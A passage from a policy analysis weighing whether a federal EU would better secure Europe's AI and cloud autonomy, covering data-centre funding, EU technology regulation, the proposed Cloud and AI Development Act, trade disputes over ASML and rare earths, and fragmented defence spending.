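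Delays would matter more than the cost of grid connections. If a federation began construction in January 2028, the first sites would open in early 2030 at American speed but only in mid-2031 at German speed. Buying the processors early would make a delay more harmful. If they are useful for five years and sit idle for 18 months until the grid connection is ready, they lose almost a third of their working life.

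A federation could set deadlines for permits and plan power lines across borders, but the EU can already pass energy laws by qualified majority. Local authorities would have to approve most sites under either system. Faster approvals would also help private companies and cost the public far less than the levy.

### Would a federation use the money better?

A federation could borrow against future revenue and build sooner. If it paid 3% interest and used the levy to repay the debt over five years, it could borrow about €440 billion at once, enough for 11 gigawatts. But it could not spend the money that quickly, because it would need more than five million processors, for which demand already exceeds supply, and grid connections for all of them. Borrowing over 20 or 30 years would suit power lines, but taxpayers would still be paying for the processors long after they were obsolete.

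A federation could also choose sites by cost rather than nationality. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) provides for at most seven gigafactories and expects them to be in at least seven member states. Governments are more willing to pay for a site in their own country. A federal agency might instead build two or three very large sites where power is cheap and grid connections are quick. This would help most with training frontier models, which requires many processors working closely together. Several smaller sites work well for running finished models and put less strain on any one grid.

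Critics can reply that the United States built its AI capacity mainly with private money. Its 2022 chips law provided $39 billion for factory subsidies over several years, a small fraction of what the four big technology companies now invest in a single year. Those companies had large profits and millions of cloud customers before the AI boom. This is strong evidence that America's lead did not come from a federal budget. It doesn't show that public money would fail in Europe, which has no companies of that kind and may need another way to start. But a publicly funded data centre needs customers too, and if European firms don't fill it, the owners will probably rent it to American ones.

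Federal politicians also like to direct spending to their home states. The same American law authorised $10 billion for regional technology hubs, and in 2023 the government named 31 of them across 32 states. Congress has since provided only a small part of the money. The chip factory subsidies were more geographically concentrated, because companies had largely chosen their sites before they applied. A European federation could copy this by letting investors propose locations and judging those locations only on cost and speed, although its chamber of states would have strong reason to object.

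National governments could spend this much without a federation. In 2025 Germany decided by itself to borrow €500 billion for infrastructure over 12 years, or roughly 1% of its output a year. If every member state spent half that share of its output on data centres, together they would match the levy. France and Italy would find this harder because their debts are much larger. Federal borrowing would help them most, which German voters may well see as a reason to oppose it.

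## Rules for technology firms and public purchasing

The EU acts most like a federation when it regulates technology companies. A qualified majority of governments can pass a law that binds all 27 countries, and the Commission enforces several of these laws itself. If acting as one makes Europe more autonomous, the effect should be visible in this area.

### Four laws and their enforcers

The GDPR has applied since 2018. Organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU need a legal ground for doing so, such as consent or a contract, and must let people see their data and often have it deleted. National authorities enforce the law. When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its European headquarters takes the lead. Ireland's authority leads for Apple, Google, Meta and TikTok. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is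 higher.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need in order to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals' and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Only the Commission can fine gatekeepers, by up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated offences.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and to give reasons when they remove a post. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they create, for instance to children or elections, and give researchers access to data. The Commission supervises these platforms, and national regulators supervise most others. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

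The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets safety and documentation duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises model developers, while national authorities handle most other cases. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses and 3% for breaches by model developers.

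### Fines and a postponement

The Commission issued its first DMA fines in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data. Each fine was about 0.14% of the company's annual revenue. Both companies challenged their fines in court. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first DSA fine, of €120 million, to X, partly for misleading users with its blue check marks.

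European regulators imposed larger fines under older laws. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law for favouring its own advertising technology. The Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025 for sending Europeans' data to China, and TikTok appealed. American threats of retaliation may partly explain the Commission's restraint under the newer laws, but these were also its first cases under those laws.

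The high-risk duties in the AI Act were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's technology laws. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that governments responded with 226 pages of comments and amendments, which it interprets as a growing wish to regain control over sensitive parts of the law. The governments still reached a deal with the Parliament on 7 May 2026, which the Parliament approved on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change took effect in July and postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules,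 such as lifts.

The EU therefore changed a major law in eight months without a federal government. The rest of the package is moving more slowly. Governments agreed on their position on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents only in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to the rest of the world. A company that sells in Europe has to follow European rules there, and if making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, it will follow them everywhere. Apple put a USB-C port on every iPhone it launched from 2023, although only the EU was about to require one. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018. Governments also copy EU laws, as Brazil did with the GDPR.

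The effect seems weaker for AI, mainly because a company can easily vary an online service by country, whereas a phone maker would need a second production line to make a different phone for Europe. Apple released its AI features for the iPhone in the United States in October 2024 but held them back in the EU until the following spring, blaming the DMA. A paragraph in the licence for Meta's Llama 4 models bars people and companies based in the EU from using them directly.

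Rules about how developers train and test a model may spread further, because few companies would train a separate model for Europe. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, though Meta refused. That same year, California passed a law that overlaps with the code by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. But California is home to most of these companies and might have passed the law without the EU's example.

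Legal power also doesn't guarantee that the EU will know what a model can do. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Act gives the AI Office a legal basis to seek some oversight of Anthropic's Mythos if the company plans to offer it in the EU. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill, yet it published tests of the model's hacking abilities within six days.

### Rules and supply

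All four laws govern how companies behave while they serve Europeans. They work because companies want to keep their European customers, and regulators can, as a last resort, restrict or ban a service. That threat is credible against a social network, which Europeans could do without, but nearly useless against a company that stores a hospital's patient records, because a ban would cause the loss of service that the hospital fears.

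European cloud providers lost about half their market share between 2017 and 2022, although the EU already had full power to regulate the market. This counts against the idea that political division is the main reason for Europe's weakness, at least in cloud services. The DMA, DSA and AI Act did not cause the loss, because they all took effect later.

Some rules can make Europe less vulnerable. The Data Act, another EU law, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans them from charging for the switch. This shortens the time Europe would need to replace a supplier. The Commission now wants to use public purchasing to help create alternative suppliers, which the Data Act doesn't do.

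### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the United States suspended access to Fable 5. The Act would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels" and specify which level public bodies need. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the Act builds on national schemes, notably France's SecNumCloud. The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

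| Level | Location and staff | Ownership | Foreign law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and equipment in the EU; some support may come from abroad | Any | The owner's home country must not make providers report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them |
| 2 | Data, equipment, staff and support in the EU | Any, with safeguards | A foreign-owned provider must show that no foreign state or company can reach the data, disrupt the service or impose foreign sanctions through it |
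| 3 | As level 2, with EU citizens as staff | European, or from a country the Commission has approved | An approved country must have no power to make the provider disrupt its service or enforce foreign sanctions |
| 4 | As level 3, with stricter security certification | European only | No foreign state or company may control how the software develops |

Providers assess themselves for level 1 and pay an independent auditor for the other levels. The authority in the provider's home member state then decides, and authorities in other member states have 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission can settle the dispute.

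Each national government would decide which level its public services need. Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, it would have to identify the activities that contribute to "the preservation of public order" and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would use level 1. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a government that chose too low a level.

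The levels apply when public bodies buy cloud services for their own use. Under the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a buyer could ignore them if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had failed, or if complying would impose a "disproportionate cost". Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the proposal does not define this term. For AI systems and innovative cloud services, buyers would also have to score bidders on their contribution to Europe's technology industry, but this score could not decide the contract.

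### A hospital network at each level

For example, a government might decide that a public network of ten hospitals needs level 1 for its website and staff training, level 2 for patient records, and level 3 for the system that directs ambulances.

The website could stay with Microsoft, as long as the data and equipment were in the EU. If the United States cut off the service, the site would go down, but doctors could still treat patients.

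An American-owned company could also store the patient records if its equipment and staff were in Europe and it passed the audit. Whether it passed would depend largely on how strict the auditor was. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The hospitals could protect the records by encrypting them and keeping the keys, but the company could still switch off the service. To prevent that, European staff would have to be able to run the system without the American parent, perhaps for months. Amazon opened a separate cloud in Germany in January 2026 that it says can work this way.

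For the ambulance system, the network would need a provider under European control, though the provider could still use American software. The French company S3NS, which belongs to the defence group Thales, already sells a service based on Google's cloud technology and has France's SecNumCloud certificate. If Google stopped sending updates, the system would keep running for a while, but unrepaired security flaws would accumulate. Level 3 therefore requires a plan for moving to other software.

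Few hospitals would need level 4. Only about 1% of public activities, including defence, would need it, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

The network would have up to 12 months to move any system that needed a higher level. That is very little time to move patient records, which connect to laboratory equipment, pharmacies and billing. A private hospital would have no such duty, although the Commission could later impose one in critical sectors. Servers at every level could contain American processors, because the criteria don't cover hardware.

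### Who would qualify

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future argue that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1, where American companies can qualify fairly easily, and level 2 does not exclude them either. They also worry that public bodies will feel unable to ask for more than the levels require.

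Judging by their numbers, the Act could change the market only modestly. If public bodies make up a fifth of Europe's €61 billion cloud market, and the 30% of activities above level 1 account for 30% of their spending, those activities are worth about €3.7 billion a year. Even if European companies won all of that business, their market share would rise from 15% to only about 20%. They would still gain steady customers, which might help them borrow money and attract other customers. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026) reports that governments and regulated industries are already starting to consider sovereignty when they award contracts.

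The United States appears to be ineligible for the exception at level 3. A country can be approved only if it has no measures that compel a provider to interrupt its service, and the June order to Anthropic suggests that Washington has such powers. But the Commission would decide, and Irion and Warso fear that it would come under political pressure. They want it to consult the public before deciding and to publish its reasons.

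American companies could also build many of the new data centres. The Act aims to triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years, partly through zones with faster permits and grid connections. It also lets the Commission designate data centres as strategic projects if they meet two of five criteria, none of which concerns ownership. The criteria include supporting the electricity grid and having innovative features. Connect Europe (2026), which represents large telecoms companies, warns that a few large actors could crowd out smaller ones. Its members want to build data centres themselves, but the concern is reasonable because American companies have far more money and can sign contracts sooner.

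American companies, by contrast, complain that the Act would cost too much. *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) presents a study for the CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google. The study puts the Act's cost at €115 billion, six times the Commission's estimate, which would make that estimate about €19 billion. The CCIA has an interest in a high figure. But the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, had also asked the Commission to include the costs of switching providers in its summary of costs and benefits.

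The Parliament seems to want a strong law. In January 2026 a large majority, from the centre-right to the Greens, called for an ambitious one, according to heise online's *Digital liberation*. In November, while working on a draft report, members said the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the telecoms group liked the draft's direction but warned against extending the duties to private operators of critical services.

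The governments in the Council have an equal say, and they have disagreed about this subject for years. EU officials have been drafting a common security certificate for cloud services since 2020, but governments still have not adopted it. France wanted the certificate to exclude providers subject to foreign law, while the Netherlands and others feared losing access to American services. By the end of November 2026, the Council and the Parliament had not begun final negotiations on the new Act.

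### One enforcer

A federation could replace the 27 national systems for enforcing data protection with one agency. Ireland, whose economy depends on American technology companies, would then no longer lead the most important cases against them. In 2023 the Irish authority proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States. The board of national authorities overruled it, and Meta had to pay €1.2 billion. The new cloud Act would create a similar problem because the provider's home country would decide first and be responsible for enforcement.

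The EU doesn't need to become a federation to have a single enforcer. The DMA already has one, and governments could amend the GDPR by qualified majority to create another. They have chosen a smaller reform, which will set deadlines for cross-border cases from April 2027. A single enforcer may not be tougher than national regulators, judging by the modest DMA fines.

National authorities sometimes act faster than the Commission. When Meta changed its terms to keep rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, Italy's competition authority ordered it in December 2025 to suspend the change. The Commission told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose a similar measure, so Italy would have had to wait if there had been a single European enforcer.

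### One purchaser

A single large buyer can do more for a young company than hundreds of small ones that each have their own paperwork. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a ten-year cloud contract worth $600 million. The contract was a small part of Amazon's cloud revenue, but it helped persuade cautious customers that the service was secure. European public bodies mostly buy separately, so a start-up that wins a contract in Lyon has to bid from scratch to win one in Leipzig.

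The new Act would let the Commission buy cloud services and AI systems on behalf of national and local bodies, or buy in bulk and resell to them, once at least two member states had signed an agreement. The hospital network could join even if its own government stayed out. Joining would be voluntary, so the Commission could not promise a supplier much business until enough buyers had joined.

A federal government could make such a promise for its own ministries and armed forces. But in the full federation defined earlier, the member states would keep control of hospitals, schools and local police. A European federal government would not choose the cloud provider of a city hospital in Kraków, just as the US federal government doesn't choose one for a city hospital in Chicago. A federation would therefore add a large buyer for defence and central administration, but the member states would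 still control most of the public services in this example.

### National exceptions and large mistakes

Under the cloud Act, France might require level 3 for patient records while Spain accepted level 2. A start-up that had passed only the level 2 audit could store records for public hospitals in Spain but not in France. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, also complains about fragmentation on the CCIA's behalf. A federation could assess the risks once for all its members and allow fewer exceptions. The Commission's power to overrule weak assessments would achieve part of this, but France could still be stricter than Spain.

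When rules are uniform, a mistake in them also affects every member state. In 2009 the EU required websites to ask for consent before storing most cookies (small files that track visitors) on people's devices. Websites responded with pop-ups that most people dismiss without reading. The Commission proposed a replacement in 2017 and withdrew it in 2025 after years of deadlock. It proposed new cookie rules that year in the Digital Omnibus, but they were still not law in November 2026.

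A bad law does less damage when it covers only one American state. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect, and other states could watch and choose differently. However, companies dislike having to follow many state laws.

The delay to the AI Act shows that the EU can correct a mistake within months when most governments want to. A federation might do so more often, because members of its parliament could propose repealing a bad law themselves, whereas today only the Commission can propose most EU laws. Under the cloud Act, the Commission would have to review the technical criteria at least every 18 months and could amend them unless the Parliament or the Council objected. But a hospital required to change providers would have to do so within 12 months, so it could finish an expensive move before the Commission realised that the criteria were wrong.

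## Bargaining with the United States and China

Draghi argues that other powers respect the EU where it has federated, as in trade, and divide it where it has not, as in foreign affairs. He cites the trade agreements with India and Latin America as examples of this respect. EU governments approved the agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur by qualified majority in January 2026, although France, Poland and three others voted against it. Under the unanimity rule used in foreign policy, any one of the five could have blocked it. Yet six months earlier the same Commission, with the same trade powers, had accepted much worse terms from the United States.

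### Who decides what

The Commission negotiates tariffs and trade agreements for all 27 countries, and the Council usually approves the result by qualified majority. But sanctions need unanimity, and most of those on Russia need another unanimous vote every six months, which gives each government a regular chance to ask for something in return for its vote.

In the EU, national governments decide on exports of sensitive goods. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that the EU has no equivalent of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that issues and enforces export licences.

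Investment screening will stay national too, because the Commission's opinions on foreign takeovers will not bind the government concerned (SEMI Europe, *EU Policy Brief*, 2026). American officials therefore talk to Brussels about tariffs, to The Hague about ASML, and to the target company's national government about a takeover.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

In late 2021 China blocked imports from Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name. The EU had no quick way to respond, and in 2023 it adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument. This law applies when a foreign state restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or one of its members change a policy. It has four stages:

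1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm this by qualified majority. The Council has eight weeks, or ten in exceptional cases.
3. The Commission negotiates with the foreign government. It also sets a date for deciding whether to respond, normally within six months.
4. If the coercion continues, the Commission adopts countermeasures after a committee of national officials has voted on them, again by qualified majority.

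The EU would take about a year to retaliate if every stage took its full time, though it may act faster. It can then impose tariffs, exclude foreign companies from public contracts, limit their investments, restrict their services or suspend protection of their intellectual property.

Intellectual property may be a better target than cloud services, which European customers need. For instance, the EU could let European firms use certain American patents without paying. But foreign companies might then hesitate to bring new technology to Europe.

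The EU can also use this law to restrict exports, including exports of goods that already need a licence. A qualified majority of governments could therefore block exports of ASML's machines even if the Dutch government objected. A federation would have similar power but could use it faster. EU leaders discussed the law during the 2025 trade dispute and the 2026 Greenland crisis but did not use it in either.

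### ASML's licences

So far the United States has influenced ASML's exports more than the rest of the EU has. In 2018 a Chinese chipmaker ordered an EUV machine, and the Dutch government issued a licence for it. American officials objected, and when the licence expired in 2019, before ASML had shipped the machine, the government did not renew it.

Restrictions on the older DUV machines followed in stages. In October 2022 the United States limited sales of American chipmaking tools to China, and then asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. From September 2023 the Dutch government required licences to export ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which shine light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns. The EU's common export control list did not include these machines, so the Netherlands used a clause in EU law that lets a member state add controls for public security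 without the consent of the other 26.

A few weeks later the United States applied its own export rules to two older ASML models, on the grounds that they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted the American restriction by adding these models to its own list, so that the Dutch government, rather than the American one, would again decide ASML's licence applications.

The US Congress may now go much further. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill from April 2026, would force allies to align with American export controls on China (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). It would ban sales to China of all immersion DUV machines, some of which ASML can still supply (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). Allies would have 150 days to comply (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes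 Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told his parliament that the United States could then apply its own law to exports from their territory. ASML might also need a licence to repair machines it has already delivered, which officials would refuse by default.

The Netherlands has a lot to lose, since ASML earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China, according to CSIS. In December 2026, as a vote on the US MATCH Act approached, Prime Minister Rob Jetten criticised the bill in Paris with Emmanuel Macron beside him, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). Two days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). His government had also taken its campaign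 to Brussels, but the Netherlands is still responsible for the export licences and bears most of the risks of defying Washington.

### What a federal licensing authority could threaten

A federal authority could respond to the MATCH Act within days. It could warn that if the United States blocked ASML's sales to China, Europe would delay deliveries of EUV machines to American factories. It could also tell ASML to stop servicing machines there, which would do damage sooner because chipmakers need a steady supply of parts and engineers. The federation could compensate ASML from its own budget and spread the cost of any retaliation over 450 million people instead of the Netherlands' 18 million.

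Carrying out the threat would also hurt Europe's partners. Most EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a halt only at American factories would have a limited effect. A wider halt would hurt TSMC, which makes the Nvidia processors that Europe wants to buy.

Washington could then stop deliveries of the light sources from San Diego that ASML needs to finish its EUV machines. A federation could pay for a European light source, but developing one and qualifying it for mass production would probably take years. The United States could also restrict processors, chip-design software, military help and cloud services, whose loss Europe would feel first.

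The threat would therefore be most believable if Europe used it to defend something limited, such as its right to issue its own DUV licences. The bill's sponsors want to weaken China's chip industry and have little reason to accept serious damage to their own. Neither side would want to find out who could hold out longer, and that may be enough to produce a compromise.

European law also lets the EU forbid its companies to obey particular foreign laws, as it did in 2018 with American sanctions on Iran. Most large companies left Iran anyway, because they needed the American market more. ASML would face a similar choice, since it needs American parts. When members of parliament asked Sjoerdsma whether existing laws could protect Dutch companies, he replied that the EU had several possible measures but refused to speculate about using them.

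A federal authority might not protect ASML. Governments with large car industries could offer Washington tighter export controls on chipmaking machines in return for lower car tariffs. The Netherlands would have one vote among many in the chamber of states, and could no longer decide on the licences itself.

### The trade deal of July 2025

In July 2025 Trump threatened a 30% tariff on European goods from 1 August. The EU had a single negotiator and a credible threat, since its governments had approved retaliation against €93 billion of American goods. On 27 July von der Leyen nevertheless accepted a 15% tariff on most European exports and agreed to abolish the EU's own tariffs on American industrial goods. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

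No member state had a veto over the EU's response. France wanted a harder line, while Germany, Italy and Ireland worried about their exporters. Draghi attributes the EU's acceptance of a 15% tariff to its dependence on American military protection, which made a long trade war look dangerous. Japan, which also depends on American protection but has a single government, had accepted the same rate a few days earlier. Britain, negotiating alone, got 10%, though it had the advantage of buying more from the United States than it sells there. These comparisons fit Draghi's explanation, but they don't suggest that having a single government would have been enough to get Europe a better deal.

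US pressure over technology law continued after the deal. In late August, days after the two sides published its details, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named SAP, Spotify and Mistral among the companies that could face restrictions in retaliation. The United States also barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen EU technology law.

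The Commission can fine a large platform without national governments' approval, so a veto was not the problem here either. The Commission had to worry about retaliation in areas it does not control. In the debate *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?* (Barkin and Bradford, 2026), Bradford argues that Europe can no longer handle trade and security separately. She proposes an economic security council where the Commission and national governments would decide together on trade, defence and technology rules.

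Such a council would not need a federation, although its members could still disagree. Bradford also thinks Europe has more power than it uses, because many big American technology companies earn 20–25% of their annual revenue in the EU. In her view, concessions have taught Washington that bullying works. The August threat is some evidence for this, but the Commission still enforced EU law after the threats, fining Google in September and X in December.

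### Greenland

On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with a 10% tariff from February, rising to 25% in June, unless he got a deal to buy Greenland. All eight had sent military personnel there, and six of them were EU members. The EU had already prepared retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of US goods, which would take effect in early February unless governments extended their suspension. Macron called for the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and the European Parliament stopped work on approving the EU's trade deal with the United States. Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January, after talks with the head of NATO.

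European resistance probably helped, but share prices had also fallen sharply in New York and some Republicans in Congress had objected. This case supports Draghi more than the others here. The troops came from separate national armies, but the economic weapons belonged to the EU, and no single government could veto them. However, the EU had the same weapons in July 2025, when no territory was at stake, and it gave way.

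### Rare earths

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The rule was a response to American tariffs but applied to every country, and within two months some European car suppliers had stopped production lines. China announced wider controls in October and suspended them after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month. The Hungarian foreign policy institute HIIA (2026) says the two rounds of controls helped China force Washington to compromise on tariffs.

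The United States has one trade policy, one federal government and the world's most powerful armed forces, and it still had to compromise. A European federation would have been in a similar position, because China supplies over 90% of the EU's rare earth imports, according to Draghi. The EU could stockpile these metals without federating.

Barkin, a China specialist at the research firm Rhodium Group, thinks Europe can put pressure on China because Chinese factories need European customers. He says this would require far more unity and a willingness to accept short-term pain. Some of the largest German companies are cutting jobs at home while investing more in China, so they would suffer in a trade war that firms elsewhere in Europe might welcome.

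Germany cannot veto tariffs, though. It voted against the EU's extra duties on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and the Commission imposed them anyway. Germany's position has since shifted, and in October 2026 it joined France in proposing a trade tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods, as Reiners reports. The tool would build on the EU's existing trade powers.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, before the Netherlands had a general law on investment screening. The Dutch government came to fear that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. On 30 September 2025 it invoked a 1952 law on the supply of goods, which let it block or reverse the company's decisions. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive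 a week later.

CSIS attributes the Dutch decision partly to American pressure over a new rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a blacklisted firm. Wingtech was on the American blacklist and owned all of Nexperia.

China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped production in Mexico. A deal between the United States and China restored exports, according to Euronews. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. By then, European carmakers had already had to rely on Washington and Beijing to settle a dispute over a company in the Netherlands.

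In this case, one government had the legal power to act alone and nobody used a veto, but much of the cost fell on factories in other countries. A federal authority would have had to consider German car plants as well as Dutch technology, and it might have told carmakers to build up stocks before it acted. It could not have kept the packaging plant running, because the plant was in China.

### Pax Silica

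In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals and reduce its members' dependence on China. The Commission wanted the EU to join as a bloc but failed to get a mandate on 27 March 2026. According to Paulic's *Semiconductors*, France would have voted against the mandate. France replied that seven other countries had also asked for clarification and objected to the American approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026).

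The sceptics worried mainly that new American controls on AI chips could split the single market, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU splits on US-led initiative*. The Biden administration had published such a rule in January 2025, which exempted ten EU members from limits on American AI chips and set quotas for the other 17. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. A federation could not have stopped Washington from setting quotas, but it would have been harder to divide into favoured and less favoured buyers.

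Greece, Finland and Sweden joined Pax Silica on their own while the EU hesitated. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to present a united front to Washington, according to *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes several concessions that France and the other sceptics won. The Commission promised to inform national governments about each new step, ask for their guidance and maintain EU unity. The declaration would not be legally binding and would not change export controls or investment screening. According to Reiners, France also obtained an informal assurance that the EU need not copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines. But that assurance does not bind Congress, and the MATCH Act would impose such controls.

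The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), when Fable 5 was still unavailable. The joint statement of August 2025 commits the United States only to try to facilitate exports of advanced chips to Europe once Europe has security requirements in line with American ones. The Commission had nevertheless told governments that the statement guaranteed Europe's access to these chips. It asked for a firmer guarantee that also covered models, but did not get one.

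France's objection delayed the mandate by about two months, and in that time Europe obtained better terms. A federation probably would not have got the guarantee that the Commission failed to get. American officials want to keep control of the technology, and a European signature on a non-binding text gave them little reason to give it up. A federation could have offered them something more valuable, such as tighter controls on ASML's sales to China, but it would have lost some of its own autonomy by doing so.

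The same divisions returned in November, when the United States proposed widening Pax Silica into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain, signed the new declaration on 15 November. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands planned to sign alongside the Commission within days, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The declaration sets up working groups but contains no common list of export controls.

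### Could a federation have prevented the June suspension?

A full federation could hardly have prevented the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government made no known demand on Europe, so European negotiators had nothing to bargain over. The order also applied to citizens of Japan and Britain, which are close American allies and each have a single government.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument would not have helped. It applies only to attempts to change European policy, and there is no sign of one here. Even if the law had applied, the Commission's examination alone can take four months, and the United States lifted the controls after 18 days.

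A federal government could have threatened on the first day to stop servicing ASML's machines, but that would have been far out of proportion to the loss of two models. The United States could also have retaliated by cutting Europeans off from the other American models they were using in the meantime.

A federal EU might have obtained earlier access to Mythos 5 for a few important users. Washington let some American users return to the model before it lifted the ban, and that same month the G7 governments discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". A federal government that controlled ASML's licences and Europe's armed forces would have had more to offer in those talks than the Commission, which controls neither. At best, European security agencies would have regained access a few days sooner.

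A federation would be more useful if a cut-off were deliberate and lasted for months. A halt to servicing would then have time to affect American chip factories, and Europeans would have a stronger reason to put up with the retaliation.

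## Defence, intelligence and military AI

The EU differs most from a federation in security policy. It can ban a dangerous toy in all 27 member states, but it cannot tell the German armed forces which targeting software to use.

### The national security exemption

Article 4(2) of the TEU makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 346 of the TFEU lets a government set aside single market rules when it buys arms, and withhold information, if it considers this necessary for its essential security interests. Article 41 of the TEU keeps the cost of military operations out of the EU budget.

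The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. An army can therefore use AI to find tanks in satellite images without meeting any of the Act's requirements, while a town hall that uses AI to sort job applications will have to meet many of them. If the police later borrow the army's system, the Act covers that use.

The exemption has limits. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law still applies when a government orders telecoms companies to hand over customers' data for national security. The EU can therefore restrict some of what secret services do, but it cannot direct them or combine their work.

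### Twenty-seven defence budgets

EU governments spent €418 billion on defence in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026). The United States spent about €920 billion. Of the €115 billion that EU governments spent on equipment, 24% went to joint purchases with at least one other country and only 11% to joint purchases with other EU members. In 2007 they had set a target of 35% for joint purchases with other EU members. The agency warns that governments may underreport joint purchases.

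The gap between the EU and the United States is wider in defence research and development than in defence spending as a whole, and research and development matters more for AI than for ammunition. EU governments spent €17 billion on defence research and development, while the US defence department spent roughly €120 billion, about seven times as much, although the definitions differ. Total US defence spending is a little over twice the EU's.

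Small separate orders are a particular problem for software companies, because most of their costs come before the first sale. They also need data from real use to improve their products, but an army that treats its radar recordings as secret won't let a supplier use them to train a system for another country. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir's French rival ChapsVision has a contract with France's domestic intelligence service that a Bloomberg analyst valued at $100 million or more, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026). ChapsVision has bought 29 firms, partly so that it can be "German in Germany, Italian in Italy", whereas Palantir could sell to the Pentagon without buying a local firm in each state.

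The EU now offers governments money for defence, mostly as loans.

| Programme | Size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
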